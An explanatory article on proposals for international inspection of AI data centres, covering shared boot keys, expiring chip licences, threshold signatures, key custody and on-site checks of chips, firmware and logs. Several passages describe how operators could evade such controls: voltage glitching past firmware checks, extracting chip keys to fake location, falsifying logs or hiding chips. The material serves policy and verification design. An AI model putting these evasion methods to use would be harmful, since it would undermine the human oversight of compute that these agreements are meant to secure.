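# International inspection of AI data centres and boot keys: immunity, unannounced access and classified sites

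## Why an AI agreement would need inspectors

International inspection of AI data centres is a proposed way for states to check one another's compliance with an agreement to limit AI development. In one version, several states share control of the secret keys that AI chips need to start, the chips keep logs that nobody can alter without leaving traces, and inspectors with legal immunity may enter the buildings unannounced to check the chips and logs. No state has adopted such a system. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have long given inspectors immunity and rights of entry, and manufacturers already build start-up keys into ordinary computers and phones, but joint control of such keys by several governments has only been proposed.

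### Chips, data centres and training

An AI chip is a processor that carries out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A large data centre holds thousands of these chips, along with their power supply, cooling and network cables. Developers use the chips to train models and to run them. During training, the chips adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, step by step until the model does well on a large body of data. Running a finished model, for instance to answer users' questions, is called inference.

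Training a leading model takes so much arithmetic that it requires thousands of chips. Suppose a training run needs about 10^26 operations and one chip performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A single chip would need 2 × 10^11 seconds, or about 6,300 years. A hundred thousand chips sharing the work would need about 23 days if they lost no time to communication. In practice they lose some time because they must keep exchanging intermediate results, which requires very fast links.

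This physical bulk is why many proposals for checking AI development start from computing power, or "compute", rather than code or data. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief written by a panel of independent scientists for the UN Scientific Advisory Board, points out that anyone can copy algorithms and data, while states can count, locate and withhold chips. The compute used in frontier training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, made about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a checking system would need the cooperation of fairly few firms.

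### What states might agree to

States have not negotiated an agreement of this kind, and the proposals differ in what they would limit. The simplest would cap the compute that anyone may use to train a new model. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses this example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, has considered a wider set of goals. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart covers tracking where AI chips are, confirming that they are not being used for large-scale training, and certifying tests of what finished models can do.

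In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, made a milder proposal. Governments would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI. Once a company crossed a threshold, governments would give it incentives to shift chips and staff to other uses, such as safety research or new applications.

An agreement could also impose duties. The UN Scientific Advisory Board described a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before granting access.

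Some of these terms are easier to check than others. Anyone with access to a building can count the chips in it. A cap on training is harder to check because, as MIRI notes, most chips that run AI models can also train them. A state can therefore always claim that its chips are doing inference, and a chip count can't settle the matter because it measures a data centre's capacity, not how that capacity was used. A limit on automated research would be harder still to check, since inspectors would need to know the purpose of the computation as well as its size.

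### Keys, signatures and start-up checks

Proposals for monitoring chip activity rely on standard computer security tools. They start with firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions before any other program runs. Anyone who can replace the firmware may be able to switch off a limit or falsify a record.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a sound formula nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Two parties can therefore confirm that they hold identical firmware by comparing a few dozen characters.

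A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches that exact file, but can't sign files with that key.

In secure boot, the manufacturer fixes a public key in the chip, and at every start the chip's circuits use it to check the signature on the firmware. If the check fails, the chip does not start. The private key used to make those signatures is called a boot key. Its holders could also use it to sign a time-limited licence for a specific chip. The chip would stop working when the licence expired unless it received a new one.

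A chip with its own private key can produce evidence by signing a statement about its identity and the software it is running, which engineers call attestation. In one common form of tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry without rewriting the later ones, the hashes no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could still rewrite it from the start, so an outsider needs to keep a copy of a recent hash.

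### What remote evidence leaves open

A state that trusted attestations, logs and meter readings received over a network would have little reason to send inspectors abroad. The UN Scientific Advisory Board made a fair case for this approach. Hardware checks could confirm facts about a training run without forcing the company or agency that runs the data centre to hand over sensitive information. They would not depend on the number of available auditors, and they would suit rivals who cannot find a third party they both trust.

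An attestation can be trusted only if the chip's private key stays secret. In a location check, servers at known places send the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. The delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the servers, since no signal travels faster than light. MIRI warns that current chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and faking the location. A valid signature proves only that someone used the key, so the attacker could load the key into another device near the servers, which would answer on time while the real chip worked somewhere else.

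Instruments outside the chip avoid this weakness. The Lowy Institute cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other computation. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledged that power meters and network monitors cannot verify what is being computed, and MIRI considers indirect methods hard to protect against an operator trying to defeat them. Close monitoring of large data centres would also give a cheating state a reason to spread its training over many small ones.

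A secret data centre would send no readings to other states, so they would rely partly on national technical means to find it. This is the arms-control term for a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence collection. The Institute for Progress wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's cooperation. Satellite images cannot show which firmware a data centre's chips are running, though they may show a large building and its power lines.

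Experts disagree about how far better hardware could close these gaps. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported estimates for a system usable between states that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. One of their schemes combines special-purpose monitoring devices inside data centres with a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for running checks on private data.

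Even that scheme seems to need inspectors. Someone the other side trusts has to confirm that the devices were installed as agreed, that they monitor all the chips and that nobody has since bypassed them. Such hardware could greatly reduce the number of visits, but it is hard to see how it could replace the first one.

According to MIRI, inspectors on site could count chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and set up cameras for continuous monitoring. All of this could begin almost immediately with current technology, whereas the UN Scientific Advisory Board expected sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years to reach enough of the world's chips. But states would have to reach a detailed political agreement on who may enter and what they may see, and an inspector who can check a chip may also learn things that the operator has good reason to keep secret.

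### Sites, visits and two existing inspectorates

Arms control already has terms for such visits. An inspectorate is the body that employs or coordinates the inspectors and reports what they find, and the inspected state is the one whose territory they visit. A declared site is a facility that the state has reported under the agreement, and any other place is undeclared, whether it is a hidden data centre or an empty warehouse.

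A routine visit checks a declared site against the state's own report, without any suspicion of wrongdoing. A challenge inspection examines a named place, declared or not, because somebody suspects a violation there. Either kind can be unannounced, meaning that the operator learns of it only when the inspectors arrive or very shortly before.

Most experience with international inspections comes from two organisations. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its inspectors measure the material, compare the results with the state's accounts, and monitor it with seals and cameras between visits.

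The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles, and they visit chemical plants. The convention also lets a member state request a challenge inspection of another.

### The position in December 2026

AI has no counterpart to either organisation. The Lowy Institute treated both the technical tools and the institutions as still to be built, and suggested that Australia help build them. A country without frontier laboratories has none to favour and little use for a rival's secrets. The institute conceded, however, that Beijing is unlikely to regard a US ally as neutral.

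The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but their public statements have not mentioned inspecting each other. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides formally set up the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a dispatch from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026).

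US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

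Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions how these commitments would be verified. In August, the Institute for Progress had urged Washington to use the bilateral dialogue to prepare verification measures. Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said the leaders had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the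 G20 summit in Miami.

At the United Nations, work on verification has reached the stage of expert advice. The brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board found that a combination of approaches held "significant promise", but it does not assess the political obstacles and carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the UN's position. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the Security Council when it discussed AI and international security on 23 September 2026. Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety.

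The agreement that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said they had also agreed on "robust internal controls". Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. The reported terms cover how the companies' models behave, but they don't limit chips or training, or give any foreign government a right to check anything.

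### An illustration: one data hall and five approvers

This example is hypothetical, and its numbers come from no treaty or proposal. A state has declared a data hall with 100,000 AI chips under an agreement that caps training compute. Each chip needs a valid boot licence to work, and each licence expires after three months. Five approvers, each a state or an international body, share control of the boot key, and four must agree before the chips receive new licences. The chips record their work in tamper-evident logs. Inspectors may visit the hall without notice.

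Expiring licences let the approvers stop the chips in the hall, but only once the current licences run out. On the round numbers used earlier, 100,000 chips finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days, so an operator with fresh licences could complete nearly four such runs before the chips stopped. To act in time, the approvers would have to learn of a forbidden run while it was under way. An operator who meant to break the cap would have a strong motive to falsify the logs, replace the firmware or move some of the chips to another building. Inspectors would visit the hall to look for signs of these evasions.

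## Splitting boot keys among several states

The approvers' power over the data hall comes entirely from the boot key. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models how stakeholders could govern AI agents, treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the governing authority. If a state let one rival sign all its licences, that rival could shut down the state's data centres. Dividing control among five approvers makes this power harder to abuse, but the five can deadlock, and some ways of dividing a key hide who signed.

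### From the fixed key to the running software

Secure boot begins in the factory, where Nvidia, for example, fuses keys into its H100 AI chips (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Fusing permanently changes the silicon, so later software cannot replace the key. Once the firmware has passed the start-up check against that key, it can check further software in the same way before running it.

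Old firmware also carries a valid signature, so an owner might try to reload a version from before the licence check existed. Rollback protection blocks this with a counter that can only go up, and the chip rejects any firmware whose version number is below it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, infers from Nvidia's product documents that the H100 already has both signature checking and rollback protection.

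In Petrie's design, the chip's manufacturer signs the firmware with one boot key, and a regulator signs the licences with another. The chip reads the regulator's public key from the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration. But the manufacturer could sign another version of the firmware with a different regulator's key, or with no licence check at all. Petrie warns that a thief with the manufacturer's key could do the same. Both keys therefore have to be split, because dividing only the licence key among five states achieves little while one company, under one government's laws, can still sign firmware alone.

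Even a perfect split of the boot key leaves the chip open to attack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how an attacker can disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature, so that unsigned firmware passes. Designers can make this harder, for instance by repeating the check, but the risk is one reason to inspect the chips as well as the keys.

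### Three ways to split a key

The most direct arrangement gives each approver a complete key. The chip stores five public keys and accepts firmware only if enough of the matching private keys have signed it. Petrie and Aarne set out the procedure in a few lines of code. The program computes the firmware's hash, then goes through the attached signatures, skipping signers who are not on its list or have already been counted. It checks the remaining signatures against the stored public keys and accepts the firmware once enough are valid.

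Anyone with the file, the signatures and the public keys can repeat this calculation, so an inspector can tell which approvers' keys signed the file, even years later. A state could still claim that a thief had used its key, but it couldn't pass the signature off as another state's.

A second method splits a single key into shares. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard version in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The dealer, who divides the key, picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The three holders each receive one point on the line, (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point is not enough, because lines through it can cross the axis at every possible key. For a four-of-five split, the dealer uses a cubic curve,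 which takes four points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that too few shares reveal nothing about the key.

Shamir's method protects a key in storage but not in use. To sign, four holders must combine their shares in a device, which then holds the whole key. Anyone who copied the key at that point could later sign alone. The dealer who first divided the key could also have copied it. The signature does not show which four holders took part, since the same key produces it in every case. An inspector could confirm that the key had signed a file, but would need witnesses, video or written records to find out who had assembled the key.

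Threshold signatures let the holders of a split key sign without reassembling it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can serve each other, reports that commercial services already use them to guard cryptocurrency keys. In RSA, for example, a common type of signature, the signer raises the file's hash, h, to the power of the private key, d, and keeps the remainder after division by a public number. If five holders have shares that add up to d, each can raise h to the power of its own share. Multiplying the five results gives h^d, the complete signature, without anyone revealing a share. This version needs all five holders, but combining it with Shamir's curve lets any four sign.

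The chip receives one ordinary signature and checks it against one public key. In most threshold schemes, that signature looks the same whichever holders took part, so an inspector could identify those holders only if they had signed and kept their partial results. Cryptographers have designed variants that let an authorised party trace the participants.

Separate signatures seem best for rival states, because each state can generate its own key on its own equipment and the signatures show which states signed. The chip needs only to store a few more public keys and make a few more checks. Threshold signatures would suit chips whose circuits accept only one key. But if a manufacturer once held the whole key, splitting it later would not prove that the manufacturer had kept no copy. Shamir's method seems most useful for backups that the holders hope never to use.

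### Licences that run out

Secure boot checks a chip's firmware only at startup, so it cannot stop a chip that is already running. If the approvers withdrew their consent on the second day of a 23-day training run, an operator who kept the power on could finish the run. A new rule would also have no effect on those chips until they restarted.

Offline licensing adds a recurring check. In Petrie's version, the chip first completes secure boot and then looks in its memory for a licence. The licence must name that chip, have a higher serial number than any licence the chip has used, and carry a valid signature from the regulator. If it passes, the chip records the serial number so the licence can't be reused, and adds the licence's allowance to an internal meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

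Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which is about a week of continuous work at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for such chips. A three-month licence would need about 1.3 × 10^16 cycles. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare one-time memory on the chip, which may have only tens or hundreds of free bits. At one bit per licence, 40 bits would cover ten years of three-month licences but less than one year of weekly ones.

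If a licence runs out only as a chip does work, an operator could leave chips idle and save up their allowance, or collect unused licences in case the approvers stopped issuing them. To prevent hoarding, Petrie would require an attestation that the old licences are spent before new ones are issued. Petrie and Aarne prefer, where possible, a protected clock on the device, so that a licence expires on a set date whether or not the chip has been used. They would also have each licence specify a minimum firmware version, so that an operator has to install new rules to keep using the chips. The operator can carry a licence into the building on any medium, so chips with no outside network connection can be included.

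A licence can't enforce anything if the operator has disabled the part of the chip that reads it. Petrie concedes that a firmware-only version would be vulnerable to physical attack, though perhaps not on thousands of chips at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering by states among the open problems.

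Treaty writers have not agreed on the idea. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for enforcing or verifying an international AI agreement. Three included offline licensing, four required an authority's approval before training, and seven included on-site inspectors.

### The price of each threshold

In the running example, five approvers share the boot key and four must sign, so any two can block a licence. In general, if k of n approvers must sign, any n − k + 1 of them can block a licence.

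Suppose that each approver is unavailable 5% of the time, for example because of a technical fault or a change of government, and that these absences are independent. Signing fails when at least two of the five are absent. The chance that all five are present is 0.95^5, or 77.4%, and the chance that exactly one is absent is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95^4, or 20.4%, so signing fails about 2.3% of the time. If three signatures were enough, it would fail only when three or more approvers were absent, about 0.12% of the time.

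The lower threshold also makes forgery easier. Suppose that, over the life of the agreement, a hostile power has a 5% chance of stealing each approver's key, again independently. Its chance of being able to forge a licence is about 1 in 860 if three keys are enough, and about 1 in 33,000 if it needs four. Going from four signatures to three makes failed signings about 20 times rarer and forgery nearly 40 times more likely.

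| Signatures needed, of five | Approvers who can block | Chance that signing fails | Chance that a thief gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |

These figures describe a single attempt. Three-month licences require four rounds of signing a year, and if each round needs four signatures, the chance that at least one fails is about 9%. With weekly licences, an operator could complete less than a third of the 23-day training run after the approvers refused to renew. But with 52 rounds a year, the chance of at least one failure would rise to about 70% if four signatures were needed, compared with about 6% if three were needed. Licences short enough to interrupt a forbidden run are therefore a reason to lower the threshold, or at least to sign well before the old licence expires, so that absent approvers have time to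 return.

The weakest assumption here is that approvers fail independently. A war or a round of sanctions could remove several at once, and allied states might share a supplier whose faulty equipment exposed all their keys. Deliberate refusal doesn't occur at a fixed 5% rate either, because an approver with a grievance would withhold its signature when that would do the most harm.

### Aarne and Petrie's approver scheme

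The most developed proposal for shared control deals with this by setting different thresholds for different decisions. It is part of a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency, proposes putting a second, simpler processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip's work and can enforce rules about it. For example, it might stop a training run above a certain size unless the model had passed agreed safety checks.

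*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how several states could control those rules. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states. Whoever assembled the device would load the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor, and any change to the rules would need all the approvers' signatures. Each set of rules would have an expiry date, perhaps three months ahead, or one month while the firmware was new and likely to contain faults. If the approvers had not agreed on new rules by then, the devices would lock unless a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extended the current rules.

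With five approvers, a rule change would need five signatures and an extension three. On the figures above, a rule change would fail at the first attempt 22.6% of the time, but the approvers could try again while the old rules stayed in force. A missed extension would stop the chips, but that would happen only about 0.12% of the time. The lower threshold is also less risky than it would be in the running example, because a thief with three keys could extend the old rules but could not write new ones.

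Aarne and Petrie's extensions keep a set of rules in force for every device that runs them. The licences in the running example are for particular chips, so approvers could refuse one hall while renewing another. Aarne and Petrie discuss this power separately and are more suspicious of it, because an authority could use it against users it disliked. To limit the danger, they suggest that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough, so a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused. This protection would be very strong, perhaps too strong, because a host state that was one of the signers could license its own chips.

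### Vetoes, hostages and abuse

Requiring every approver's signature makes it hard for one camp to use the rules against another. It also lets the most risk-tolerant approver block stricter safety rules, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If four governments decided that a type of training had become dangerous and the fifth disagreed, the old rules would stand. Adding approvers makes a holdout more likely and slows every negotiation, but small states may see little reason to join without a vote. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of small states could act together as one approver.

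A supermajority could overrule a single holdout, which a major state would fear. Aarne and Petrie give the examples of rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country or press a leading state to share its technology. They therefore expect powerful states to insist on a veto. A state unsure whether it would become the leader might prefer majority voting, because the majority could restrain whichever state came to dominate.

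Expiry dates create another kind of leverage. If every extension needed unanimity, any approver could threaten to let all the devices lock unless the others met its demands. The threat would be worst from an approver that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's chips while its own kept running. Under a majority rule, no single approver could block an extension, but three of the five could still do so together. With only three approvers, two would be enough to put pressure on the third.

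Making extensions too easy allows a different kind of cheating. If one signature could extend the old rules, all five approvers might publicly sign stricter rules, and one might then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Nothing in those devices would reveal that newer rules existed. If an extension needed three signatures, three approvers who had signed the new rules would have to take part in the deception. Attestation of the firmware version would expose the old rules on any chip the other states could query, but Aarne and Petrie point out that the cheating state could report some chips as lost in transit and run them elsewhere.

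A fallback could make all these disputes less dangerous. When the rules expired, the device might continue under a basic set of rules that allowed small computations, or running models already judged safe, but not frontier training. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, but think it would be very hard to build into early versions. Petrie and Aarne note that fixing a security flaw in an irrevocable fallback would require the users' cooperation.

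Some people might welcome a veto over the whole industry, arguing that AI development affects everyone and should need everyone's consent. Aarne and Petrie think such a veto could work if states could separate research chips from those that run everyday services. Without that separation, a diplomatic dispute could shut down hospital software as well as a training run.

Aarne and Petrie lean towards agreements that only verify what chips do. If one state breaks such an agreement, the others can immediately lift their own limits. Under enforced rules, a state that had secretly learned to bypass the controls could get ahead while its rivals worked out how to free their chips, and it could refuse to sign any change that would free those chips. Aarne and Petrie say this possibility alone might make enforced rules unacceptable to important states. Ansari similarly argues that many governments would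 reject any single authority that could disable their chips remotely, and the proposals for sharing that authority have not gone beyond concepts. These are serious objections to splitting a boot key at all, and choosing thresholds carefully only partly answers them.

### Keeping the keys

An approver would normally keep its private key in a hardware security module (HSM), a sealed device that makes signatures internally and erases the key if someone tries to open it. According to Petrie and Aarne, four devices on the market in April 2025 had the top rating under the US government's standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne thought states could probably defeat even the best enclosures.

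Keys that could release every AI chip under a treaty would attract the kind of attackers described in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). This draft standard for protecting the most valuable AI models assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It calls for two people to authorise critical operations and for nobody to be alone in the most sensitive areas. The room where an approver signs would need at least as much protection.

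The internet already has a master key that people manage in public. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. All these signatures depend on one root key, which IANA manages. *Root KSK Ceremonies*, IANA's schedule, describes meetings usually held four times a year, in which representatives of the internet community take part. At a typical ceremony, the root key signs the working keys that will do the daily signing for the next three months. Some ceremonies also include other tasks, such as replacing officers or destroying old HSMs.

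Approvers could copy this two-level arrangement. Signing separate licences for all 100,000 chips in the hall would take at least 400,000 signatures every three months, far too many for witnesses to examine. Each approver could instead use its main key at a ceremony to sign one working key, and use that key to issue licences until the next ceremony. But the working keys would need the same four-of-five rule as the main ones. If a single office held one working key that could license all the chips, it could act alone between ceremonies.

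The DNS root key is a stronger precedent for keeping a key safe than for sharing control of it. Officers hold cards that unlock the hardware security module, but the module stores the complete key, and one organisation runs the process. The officers also do not represent governments with opposing interests in the result.

The history of the DNSSEC root key shows that replacing a key can take longer than planners expect. ICANN, the body responsible for the root key, had meant to change it every three years but went from 2018 to 2026 without a change, partly because of the pandemic. According to slides published by NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, staff generated a new key in 2023 but had to abandon it because its HSM had reached the end of its life. They generated another in April 2024. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* dates that key's publication to 11 January 2025 and its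 first use to 11 October 2026. Between those dates, computers that check DNSSEC had to learn the new key. Under the standard method, they trust it only after observing it under the old key's signature for at least 30 days.

The switch to the new key went ahead on schedule in October. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, says in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that ICANN received reports that the switch had affected some systems, and that the old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027. IANA plans to delete the old key in April. Branscombe (2026) had warned in *Key change* that problems were most likely where AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration.

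A boot key could be transferred in much the same way. Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change the list of approvers' keys, so the old keys could approve the new ones, and both could remain valid for one licence period. A stolen key can also be revoked when every approver must sign, because its owner still has a working copy and can use it to approve the replacement. A destroyed key is a bigger problem. If all five approvers had to sign every rule change and one had lost its only key, they could never approve a replacement. A majority could keep extending the old rules, but nobody could change them.

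Approvers would therefore want backups. Each backup is another device that someone could misuse, and another that an inspector would have to account for.

### Proving that nobody signed in secret

A state accused of signing something can't easily deny a valid signature, and a state that wants credit for signing can simply show the signature. Proving that a state hasn't signed something is much harder, because a signature is a small file and making one leaves no trace outside the device that held the key. The file could stay hidden on a memory stick until an operator loaded it into a chip. Petrie and Aarne conclude that showing a party had not signed an update would probably require evidence from every device containing its private key.

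An inspector checking key custody would start with a complete list of the devices that hold the keys, including backups and retired units. For each device, they would compare serial numbers and seals with the records of earlier visits, then check a protected counter that rises with every signature. If the counter stood at 41 and the approver could produce only 40 signed files, one signature would be unaccounted for. Aarne and Petrie propose something close to this. Each approver would keep its key inside a flexHEG processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

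Records of a ceremony would help only with the keys present at it. If an approver had copied its key while generating it, the copy could be in use elsewhere even if every counter was correct. Inspectors would therefore need to watch the key being generated, know that the HSM had no hidden way to export it, and see old devices destroyed. This would take foreign inspectors into the approvers' own cryptographic facilities, which governments may guard more closely than any data centre. Approvers could perhaps keep their HSMs side by side in one building, with each device watched by all the other approvers.

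With separate signatures, inspectors may not have to account for every approver's keys. A secret licence in the running example would need four of the five signatures, and any four approvers include at least one of any given pair. If inspectors could fully account for the keys of two approvers, they could rule out a secret licence even if the other three refused all access. With a threshold of three, they would have to clear three approvers. The number they must clear always equals the number who can block a licence. This does not work with Shamir's scheme, because a single device that once held the reassembled key could have signed everything alone.

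The same reasoning gives a reason to require unanimity for rule changes. If all five approvers must sign, a state that is certain of its own key knows that nobody has secretly changed the rules, even if it distrusts the other four. It has no such assurance about extensions that need only a majority, because three approvers could sign one without telling the other two. Neither requirement constrains a manufacturer that can still sign firmware alone. Inspectors would have to check the manufacturer's devices too, or the chip would have to require the approvers' signatures on firmware as well.

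### No working prototype

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and placed joint control of AI training in the lowest of four readiness categories, "speculative". Nobody had built such a system at the time. Ansari also listed unanswered questions, including who chooses the approvers, how they manage the keys, what happens when an approver does not respond, and how much the approvals would delay the start of a training run.

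No prototype was publicly known by early December 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, published in July, and *Resourced Authority*, published in August, are both confined to proposals and models. In November, *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) described ways to build emergency shutdown systems into each layer of AI technology, from the viewpoint of policymakers who might want them.

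The separate parts are much further along than the combined system. Secure boot is in commercial chips, companies sell threshold signing, and engineers have built an early flexHEG device that measures a chip's power use. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a basic firmware version of offline licensing might take three months to develop and a sturdier one six months. Protection built into the chip would take far longer. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with integrated flexHEG hardware would displace others in frontier development about four to eight years after a manufacturer started work. A first test of joint control could use existing chips. Five organisations could stand in for the approvers, license a few racks, and see what happens when two of the organisations stop responding.

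## Checking chips, boot software and logs on site

An inspector standing next to a running AI chip cannot tell whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Inspectors would have to rely on indirect evidence, some from the hardware in front of them and some from records that chips and instruments made before the visit. No treaty sets out a procedure for this, so the visit described below is an illustration that combines steps from several proposals. It takes place in the declared data hall with 100,000 chips.

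### One visit, step by step

Inspectors first check the state's inventory, which lists every chip's serial number, rack and slot. They count the racks and servers, then open some servers they choose and compare the chips inside with the list. A missing chip may be in use in an undeclared building, while an extra one suggests that the state has been buying or moving chips without reporting them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the main purpose of counting chips and installing cameras is to ensure that declared chips stay where they are.

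Broken chips complicate the count because the operator could report working chips as broken. If 5% of 100,000 chips failed each year (an illustrative rate), the operator would have to account for 5,000 broken chips annually. Inspectors would therefore want to see the broken chips or watch them being destroyed.

Inspectors next check the seals and cameras that earlier inspectors left behind. A seal is meant to reveal whether anyone has opened a door or case, not to keep people out. One type is a loop of optical fibre. When an inspector closes it, a blade cuts some of the strands at random, so light shone through the loop forms a pattern that is very hard to reproduce. Inspectors photograph the pattern and compare the photograph with the seal on the next visit. They also check the camera housings for damage and the footage for gaps. If the footage shows technicians wheeling out servers, the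 repair records should contain a matching entry.

The inspectors then pick chips at random and request a fresh attestation from each. Their own device sends the chip a random number. The chip combines that number with its identity and the hash of the firmware it booted, signs the result with its private key and sends it back. The device checks the signature against the public key that the manufacturer registered for that serial number. It also checks that the reply contains the random number it just sent, so that the operator can't reuse an old reply from when the chip was running the right software.

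To check the firmware, the inspectors compare its hash with the hash of the version the approvers signed. They have to bring the approved hash with them, since the operator could supply a false one. A match shows that the chip started with the approved file, but not that the file is free of hidden functions. For that, the approvers' engineers would have to read the source code beforehand, compile it themselves and arrive at the same hash.

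Physical access to a chip can weaken attestation, so inspectors also have to examine the hardware. They might look for signs of rework on the circuit boards and take a few chips away for closer study. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking whether a scan of a chip matches its intended design as an unsolved research problem.

A fresh attestation describes only the software on the chip at the time of the visit, so the inspectors use the logs to check the weeks since the last visit. The operator has been sending a short fingerprint of each day's log to the approvers, who store it where the operator cannot change it. The inspectors recompute the fingerprints from the logs in the hall and compare them with the stored ones. Meanwhile, other inspectors can interview technicians about repairs and unusual jobs. Baker and colleagues value interviews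 because they need little new technology, though they are less reliable if the staff are good at lying.

### How many chips to test

Software could send a challenge to every chip in the hall, but a person has to open a server to look at the chips inside. At five minutes a chip, examining all 100,000 would take one person about 8,300 hours, or four working years, so inspectors would examine a sample.

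If someone has altered a fraction f of the chips, each random draw misses the altered chips with probability 1 − f, so n draws include at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. If the operator has altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including an altered one. If it has altered only 10 of 100,000 chips, that chance falls to about 3%.

| Altered chips, of 100,000 | 30 samples | 300 samples | 3,000 samples | Time these chips need for 10^26 operations |
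|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 630 years |
| 100 | 3% | 26% | 95% | 63 years |
| 1,000 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% | 6.3 years |
| 25,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 93 days |

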